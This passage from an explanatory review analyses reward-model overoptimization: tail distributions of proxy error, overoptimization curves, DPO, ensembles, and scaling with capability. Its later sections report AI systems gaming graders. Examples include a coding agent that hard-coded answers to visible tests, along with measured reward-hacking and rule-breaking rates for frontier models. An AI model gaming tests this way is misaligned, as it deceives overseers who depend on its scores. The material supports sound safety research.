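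Gui and colleagues prove a more worrying version, in which errors are normal but their variance depends on V. Best-of-n then converges on whichever true value has the largest error variance. How rare an error must be to produce a score of s depends mainly on s²/σ², where σ is the error's standard deviation, so at high enough scores a larger σ outweighs any fixed advantage in true value. In some of their simulations, V ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and the worst options had the noisiest scores, so the theoretical limit was −1.73, the worst value available. In one case, the selected options were worse than the random average within 512 draws. In another simulation, V declined even though the proxy ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

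### Measuring the tail of a reward model

Nobody can observe X directly for most language tasks, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward U instead. They plotted the sorted scores against those expected from a normal or exponential distribution, and they also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the top k scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of the results. As k varies, the estimate stays near a fixed number for a power law, such as 1/3 for the 1/x³ tail, but keeps changing for a light-tailed distribution.

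The first test used 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Scores from a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked approximately normal. Scores from a larger one, Starling 7B, were harder to interpret, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. In the second test, Starling scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. These scores looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The second test is more relevant because a developer would start from a language model, not from random tokens.

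Since sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also used the reward model's gradients to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence had a reward of 2.2377, but the logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy returns this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats.

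Kwa and colleagues report the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but that expression equals 0.0190. The reported gain is correct only if the base model's average reward is −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.5706. The conclusion is the same either way, because selecting the top scorers at the same KL divergence would raise a normally distributed reward by about 4.9 standard deviations. For the rare sequence to raise the average by even 5 points, its reward would have to be about 500 points above the base.

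The search is good evidence against nonsensical exploits with enormous rewards. It is weaker evidence against fluent exploits, because it looked for high reward without regard to how likely the base model was to write the text. A text with a slightly lower reward but a far higher probability could be exploited with a much smaller shift away from the base model.

### Newer reward models

More recent measurements also suggest light tails, at least in the range that sampling can reach. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to attempts at competition mathematics problems. In nine examples beyond its initial two, the full distributions were skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely matched the tail of a normal distribution. The top 20% is still far less extreme than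 the one-in-a-million outputs that matter under strong optimization.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For one problem set and one language model, they fitted several distributions to the scores. For wrong answers scored by Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, a skewed normal distribution passed the test of fit in 43% of cases, compared with 23% for an ordinary normal distribution and 27% for Student's t distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Allowing for skew therefore improved the fit more than allowing for a heavy tail, although tests of this kind depend mostly on the bulk of the scores.

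Yano and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers, which is closer to measuring the error itself. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 pairings of a reward model with a set of answers that they tabulate, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log n), so the group with the larger σ eventually takes the lead. Writing μ for the mean score, and R and W for right and wrong answers, they estimate the crossover at

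n ≈ exp( (μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(σ_W − σ_R)²) ).

For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on school mathematics problems, the average figures predict that selection becomes harmful at about 120 draws. Yet accuracy over all the test problems kept rising, from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192. One reason may be that the wrong answers' scores were skewed downwards, which shortens their upper tail. Average variances are therefore a poor guide to when selection becomes harmful, though they do show that the assumption of independent error is wrong.

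Gui and colleagues measured the accuracy of the top-scoring answers and did not try to classify the tail. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one of them, picking the best of 32 answers with a Starling 7B reward model was about 16 percentage points less accurate than picking one at random. Kwa and colleagues had found approximately normal scores for a Starling model of the same size, so a light-tailed score distribution offers little protection when wrong answers get the highest scores.

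The spread of the top scores was also no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. The accuracy of the top scorers predicted it very well, and so did the ordinary measure of how often a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Both require knowing which answers are right, whereas plotting the scores doesn't.

Definitions of a heavy tail also differ. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. They recommend selecting more cautiously in that case, but a tail that is heavy by their definition need not be heavy by the one Kwa and colleagues use.

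### From scores to errors

A sample of 16,000 outputs can still miss rare exploits, like the smaller tests discussed earlier. Finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, only exploits more common than about one in 5,300, while reinforcement learning at 10 nats can concentrate entirely on outputs that make up one in 22,000 of the base distribution. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that changing how the top fraction δ of scores relates to true value has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. Even a technically heavy-tailed error can look harmless at large n. In their simulations with a Student's t error that had 30 degrees of freedom, best-of-n was still improving at 512 draws, although it must eventually return to the base average.

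Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length has a heavy tail, because it can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences above 10²⁰⁰⁰, so this maximum may be far higher than a sample would suggest. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

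A designer can also cap the score. If no score can exceed 10 and the base average is zero, exploits that occur 1% of the time can add at most 0.1 to the average reward, which rules out the c/t construction for large gains. But clipping the reward changes what the system optimizes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if both received the same clipped reward.

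A bounded score doesn't rule out harmful exploits either. In the earlier worked example, all errors are light-tailed, yet best-of-n ends at −10 because the worst outputs have the largest errors. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and output quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline, even though open reward models appear light-tailed.

The proxy reward U, which is the sum of the true value V and the error X, can be light-tailed even when V and X are both heavy-tailed, if their extremes cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. It seems less unusual when true value includes rare disasters. For example, a coding agent might receive scores between 0 and 10, while the damage from its worst mistakes has no such limit. The error is then heavy-tailed because the damage is, and a plot of the scores won't show it.

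The published measurements cover learned reward models. As of October 2026, there appear to be none for rubric graders, which are language models that score answers against written criteria, or for automated checkers such as unit tests. For a checker that only passes or fails an answer, the rate of false passes matters more than the shape of a tail. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are right and pass, while 1% are wrong and pass. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, about one in 21 of the passing answers it returns will be wrong, however large n is. An adversary choosing from the same sample would return a wrong answer whenever the sample contained a false pass.

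## What reward-model overoptimization curves show

Researchers can pick a stand-in for the true goal, optimize the proxy with increasing pressure, and plot how the stand-in's score changes, without measuring the tail of the proxy's error. These plots often show overoptimization, a range of pressure in which the proxy score still rises while the true value falls. They are the most direct evidence that strong optimization of a reward model can do harm. However, they record averages, so they don't show which answers the search picks, and worst-case selection is a claim about those answers.

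### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues needed the true value of a very large number of answers, and collecting it from people would have cost too much. They instead used a gold reward model, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters whose score counts as the true value V. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

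They then optimized the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, using up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They scaled the gold scores to mean 0 and variance 1 for the initial model. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The results for a single question are much less tidy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the correct one, "A sponge", so it is fallible too. Its mistakes could account for some of the measured decline, and could also hide declines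 that people would notice.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method. They wrote the formulas in terms of d = √KL, because scores rise roughly in proportion to d. For best-of-n the formula is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty strength that earlier sections called β.

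Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The table gives each curve's peak and the point where it returns to its starting level.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
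| Back to the starting level at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL at the return, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the position of the maximum.)

Under the formula, a best-of-n curve that peaks at 4 nats (about 150 draws) falls back to its starting level at 16 nats (about 24 million draws).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They collected the data up to 60,000 draws only afterward, and the formula predicted it well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails there. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

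For both methods, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β. The peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β from 0.5α to 0.4α moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than using new ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

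### Whether the fit identifies the cause

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients as measures of two kinds of Goodhart effect. If the error were independent and normal, the gold score would be a constant fraction of the proxy score. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, so the gold score would too, but with a lower slope. They therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data.

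A good fit doesn't prove this interpretation, because almost any proxy produces the best-of-n formula at low pressure. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study the exact solution for a KL penalty. They prove that, for a small KL divergence, the change in true value is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The proof uses a Taylor expansion and requires scores that are bounded or have light enough tails, but it assumes nothing about why the proxy fails. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true value, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true value. B depends partly on whether the proxy scores are skewed.

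Skew alone can make β positive. Suppose true value rises linearly with the proxy score, so harder optimization always helps, but the proxy scores have a longer tail below the average than above it. With a skewness of −1, B is about −0.24 times A. Extrapolating from a fit at low optimization pressure would then predict a peak at 4.5 nats, even though the true value never falls. The curve bends only because high proxy scores are scarce, and the proxy's own curve bends for the same reason.

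Skew can't explain Gao and colleagues' results, because their proxy curves bent much less than their gold curves. Skew also can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so that fall rules out a straight-line relation between the two scores.

A fall in true value at high optimization pressure doesn't show that the cause is extremal Goodhart. Independent heavy-tailed error, which is just noise, also makes true value fall, and so can normal error whose variance depends on the true value. Gao and colleagues say that the cause must be either noise that violates their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect. They also expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, a reward model might favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then raise the proxy score without adding information,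 and researchers could not distinguish this from noise by α alone.

The coefficients are therefore useful for prediction but weak evidence about mechanisms. To identify the cause, an experimenter would have to look at how the errors vary with true value among the top-scoring answers.

### What a KL penalty changes

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. So if the gold score starts to fall at 10 nats under reinforcement learning, best-of-n isn't necessarily safe up to 10 nats. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores early on, but its gold score peaked higher.

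In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may require more training steps to reach that KL. If the penalty only determines where on the curve training stops, a designer who can't observe the true value still has to know roughly where the peak is, whereas if it raises the curve itself, a stronger penalty offers some protection even when the designer guesses the peak wrongly.

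### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a reward model to them. An answer's implicit reward is the strength of the KL penalty times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. Training adjusts the model to make these rewards match the comparisons.

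Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. They measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak penalty did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so a bias towards long summaries can't be the only cause.

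Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization to preference comparisons that leave much of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely at first. One person prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The training loss is lowest whenever the model gives the first two answers equal probability. They could each have a probability of one half, or they could both have a probability near zero while nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody compared with anything.

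In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The training loss doesn't depend on whether those sequences are good or bad. This is an extreme form of indifferent selection, because the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalize and nothing searches for bad answers.

These results also show that the shape of a curve can establish little. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Larger models also overoptimized less, but in DPO the same network is both the optimizer and the implicit reward model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of improving each.

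### Curves that rise, fall, peak or dip

An imperfect proxy need not produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its error can be arbitrarily large, but it still ranks answers perfectly, so a harder search never does systematic harm.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four shapes for a best-of-n curve. True value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise to a peak and then fall, or dip and then recover.

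A short calculation shows where these shapes come from. Let r(u) be the average true value of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The mean true value of the winner is the average of r(u) with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and integrating by parts gives the slope of the curve with respect to n:

slope = ∫ r′(u) × uⁿ × (−log u) du, from 0 to 1.

The slope is therefore a weighted sum of r′(u), the rate at which true value changes with the proxy percentile. The weight is largest at u = exp(−1/n), which is the 37th percentile at n = 1, the 90th at n = 10 and the 99.9th at n = 1,000. As n increases, the direction of the curve depends on a shrinking group of answers at the top. The curve peaks if true value rises with the percentile across most of the ranking but falls near the top, and it dips and recovers if the reverse is true.

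A best-of-n curve can't turn more often than r(u) does, but it can turn more than once. Khalaf and colleagues claim that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. If r(u) = 27u − 48u² + 25u³, however, the mean true value is 3.75 at n = 1, 4.00 at n = 2, 3.78 at n = 10 and 3.95 at n = 100, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. Their method for choosing n looks for a single turning point, so it could stop at the wrong one.

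Their experiments used a gold reward model trained on human preferences and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score peaked, they could find the best n, the number of answers to select from. They point out that if a proxy conflicts with the gold model throughout, it is best not to select at all.

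A more artificial test used a proxy that was accurate except among its top 5% of answers, where its relation to true value was reversed. The test compared best-of-n with a softer selection rule, which sometimes returns an answer other than the top scorer. From about 50 draws, the best setting of the softer rule gained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Finding this setting requires a sample of true rewards.

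Quality can also stay flat while the system exploits the proxy. Wahi describes a production system whose reasoning passed a judge 23.1% of the time before a prompt change and 80.0% after it. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. A test only for a fall in quality would have missed this.

### How much the preference data can support

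If the proxy is the problem, more comparisons should allow more optimization. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the benefit. They assume that true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The argument has four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.
2. On average, at most 2pM of these answers are relevant to a new prompt.
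3. Any other answer keeps the average expected value, as explained earlier.
4. The most a designer can gain is therefore the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), as for normal error earlier. Both limits apply, so the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order. The gain scales as √min(log M, K), which implies that K should grow in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which means ten times as many draws.

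They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each M, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, which is not a significant difference. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. When Aouad and colleagues used noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, log M fitted marginally better than √log M for the smallest proxy, explaining 95.4% of the variance against 95.1%. The fit with √log M was significantly better than with log M only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

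The experiment is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact law, because √log M increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 and is almost a straight line when plotted against log M. The meaning of M is also unclear, because more comparisons also meant more varied prompts and more training. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons and every training step used 600, so the smallest dataset contained two prompts and allowed one step, while the largest contained 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 steps. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes didn't help, which suggests that training steps alone aren't the explanation, but the variety of prompts could still be part of it.

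The law also does not specify how far true value falls beyond the peak. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the best n, so their results show what a designer could gain by knowing when to stop.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

Scoring answers with several reward models can also delay the decline. An ensemble might use the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest. If each of five models independently had a 10% chance of overrating a particular bad answer, all five would overrate it only one time in 100,000, so using the lowest score would reveal nearly every exploit.

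Reward models trained on similar data don't make independent errors. If people's comparisons favour long answers, all the models in an ensemble may learn to overrate length. Aouad and colleagues cite papers by Coste and coauthors and by Eisenstein and coauthors as evidence that robust ensembles can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and coauthors say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

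Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

A single round gains βd at the distance d where its gain peaks. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain βd(1 + log 4), about 2.4 times as much. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The extra term comes from β, so on their interpretation fresh labels reduce extremal loss but leave regressional loss unchanged.

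### Curves based on human judgements

Most published curves rely on gold models or AI judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses GPT-4o in place of people, explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track training. Rafailov and colleagues mention user studies of overoptimization and cite Dubois and coauthors' AlpacaFarm framework, but they use GPT-4 for their own curves.

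Choi and colleagues used news summaries, machine translations and short stories, each rated by several people. They took one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others' as the true value. They then gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, following the exact solution for a KL penalty, and calculated how much the true value rose. In another test, they used GPT-4o's scores for the summaries as the proxy.

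They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the curve for the rest. With human proxies, the predictions were off by 0.017 points on average, compared with 0.031 when they used A alone. At a KL of 0.10 nats, the average human rating of the summaries rose by 0.215 points when another person's ratings were the proxy, and by 0.068 when GPT-4o's scores were. Human ratings also rose for the translations and stories.

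These results confirm that modest optimization of an imperfect proxy can improve what people actually value, and that the curve initially has the expected form. They can't show a later decline, because 0.10 nats is very little optimization pressure. Even best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats by the usual formula, and the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats. Choi and colleagues make no prediction outside the range they checked, and they interpret a negative B as slowing gains, which need not lead to a decline.

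### Falling averages and the worst answers

A fall in the gold score shows that more optimization made the average answer worse. If the curve falls below its starting level, the proxy's errors must depend on the true value, because independent errors can't make best-of-n worse than a random draw.

Under the best-of-n formula, the curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL at which it peaks. It can therefore return within 10 nats only if it peaks by 2.5 nats, or about 32 draws. For any proxy whose curve peaks later, the claim that optimization ends up worse than no optimization relies on extrapolating past 10 nats.

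Worst-case selection would produce a much larger fall in gold scores. If the scores were normal with a variance of 1, picking the worst of 60,000 answers would give an average of about −4.3. Picking only among answers with high proxy scores would give a less extreme result. In the sponge riddle, the winners that Gao and colleagues list had gold scores from −0.52 to 0.55, and the lowest belonged to a single random draw. One riddle is weak evidence, but its winners look more like answers chosen without regard to gold score than like the worst ones available.

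The average can also hide a few terrible answers. An average gold score of −0.5 could mean that every answer scores −0.5, or that 90% score 0 and 10% score −5. The second case is far more dangerous if a single bad answer can do lasting damage. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed downwards. With this kind of skew, the worst answers tend to be further from the average than the best ones, so some answers can be very bad even when the average is near zero.

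Wahi separates the largest proxy error available to any policy, the error of the policies that optimization actually reaches, and the largest fall in true value along the way, which can be hard to tell apart on a curve. To test directly for worst-case selection, an experimenter could take all the answers to each prompt whose proxy scores are nearly as high as the winner's, and check whether the winner's gold score is close to the lowest among them or close to their average. Experiments that score thousands of answers per prompt with both the proxy and gold reward models already produce the necessary data.

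Gao and colleagues write that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. The formula does imply this, but best-of-n on a fixed model can't produce an unbounded loss. As n grows, the selected answer approaches the one with the highest proxy score that the model can produce, and that answer has a finite gold score.

The extrapolation can be misleading. In the worked example of a rare exploit, mean true value was 1.0 at 10 draws and −5.5 at 1,000. A curve of the form d(α − βd) through those two points predicts −18 at a million draws, but the actual mean stays at −10 because every winner is an exploit worth −10.

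The formula could also understate the harm from optimization. A gold model may share the proxy's errors, and Gao and colleagues say that their synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones because reward models are substantially correlated. An answer that exploits a shared error would raise both scores, and only people would notice the harm. They also caution that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

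## Whether more capable systems find more exploits

"Stronger optimization" can mean more search by the same system, as when a developer raises n in best-of-n. It can also mean a more capable system, which produces options that a weaker one almost never would. As Wahi notes, a language model gives some probability to every text its sampling rules allow. An exploit that first appears with the stronger model was therefore usually possible for the weaker one, but too rare to turn up.

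Suppose a weak model produces an exploit once in a billion answers, and the exploit always gets the highest score. Best-of-100 then returns it about once in ten million attempts. If a more capable model produces it once in a thousand answers, best-of-100 returns it 9.5% of the time. The weak model would need about 100 million draws to reach the same rate. The KL divergence of best-of-100 is about 3.6 nats for both models, because it compares each model with its own base distribution, so a limit on KL would treat them the same despite the difference in capability.

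Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable by training it on what its search finds. Each round starts from the model adjusted in the previous one, whereas best-of-n always samples from the same model. If each round made the exploit ten times as likely, six rounds would take it from one in a billion to one in a thousand. But training can only reinforce what the model has already produced, so the first round would need about a billion samples to find the exploit, unless milder exploits led towards it. A model that starts out more capable can find the exploit without that many samples or milder exploits to build on.

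### More search by the same agent

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The visible pass rate is the proxy U, and the hidden pass rate stands in for the true goal V, so the gap between them estimates the error.

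An outer search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and chose which version to build on. More steps did not reliably close the gap. For two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew later in the search. The worst tenth of gaps often grew too. But the effect depended on the combination of agent and search method. Keeping the version with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap, but it gave another agent, OpenCode, better hidden scores than a branching search did.

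In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained a table of stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later version, as worst-case selection between the two would have.

But deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. So the gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow because the agent fixes visible failures one at a time without learning to build the whole system, even if it never looks for mistakes in the grader.

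### Larger models, with opposite results

In an early study of capability, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings (traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. As the agents grew, true reward fell under five of the proxies, and the drop was sudden under four of those.

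One of the sudden drops occurred in a traffic task like the one that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Small models merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges and all 20 drive at 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If it stays put and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the waiting driver never reaches their destination. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have seen no sign of this strategy.

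Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability. When they gave the traffic agent finer control of acceleration, the proxy score stayed about the same and true reward fell. Better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the Atari game, longer training eventually lowered true reward under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, although the paper's summary lists no such fall for larger models.

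Capability did no harm under some proxies. Another Atari proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that left the plane motionless at the start, where it could survive without playing.)

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model being optimized had almost no effect on overoptimization. They optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both models peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Repeating the comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results.

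If rare exploits cause the decline, a tenfold rise in their base probability should make the decline start about 2.3 nats earlier under best-of-n, other things being equal. The matching peaks therefore suggest that the larger model was not much more likely to produce exploits before optimization. But Gao and colleagues tried only two model sizes, one five times the other, and the proxy scored written answers, which both models could probably make overlong or overconfident. In contrast, only some of Pan and colleagues' agents could learn to manage the traffic on a ramp.

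In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measured capability with a general knowledge test, which is a coarse measure of programming skill.

These results are compatible because more capable systems are better at honest work as well as at finding exploits. Suppose a grader only passes or fails answers, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass.

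| Model and task | Honest passes | Exploits that pass | Share of passes that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Stronger model, same task | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Stronger model, much harder task | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

The stronger model produces exploits ten times as often, but on the original task its passing answers are more likely to be genuine than the weaker model's. On the harder task, nearly every passing answer is an exploit. So greater capability helps when a genuine solution can reach the top score and the model learns to produce one, but it does harm when only an exploit can reach that score. In the highway example, stopping one car gave a higher average speed than any normal merge.

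### Rates in frontier models

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Frontier models did this in tests from 2025 and 2026, but the rates ranged from zero to more than half of attempts. Much of the difference comes from how the tests work.

How often a model reward hacks can depend greatly on the grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30%. One difference was that o3 could see the entire scoring function on the research tasks. METR warns that those tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed, so visibility may not account for the whole increase.

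The rate can be higher still when testers plant a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put known shortcuts into machine learning tasks and counted 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. *BAITBENCH* describes its result as a lower bound on how often agents exploit available shortcuts. That seems too strong, because a planted shortcut may be easier to notice than one a developer left by accident. The result is better evidence of what agents do when they find a shortcut than of how often they will find one.

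In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks where the opportunities to cheat were more natural, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. A sibling model had a rate of 0.6%, but the two differ in both the pressure applied in training and the capability that training produced, so comparing them can't show which raised the rate. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which suggests that their low rates depended partly on being able to succeed honestly.

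The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same cybersecurity tests on different models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%. The rate did not rise steadily across OpenAI's three versions. If the later versions had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Successive versions also differ in training, so even a clear trend would not show that capability caused it.

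METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
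|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

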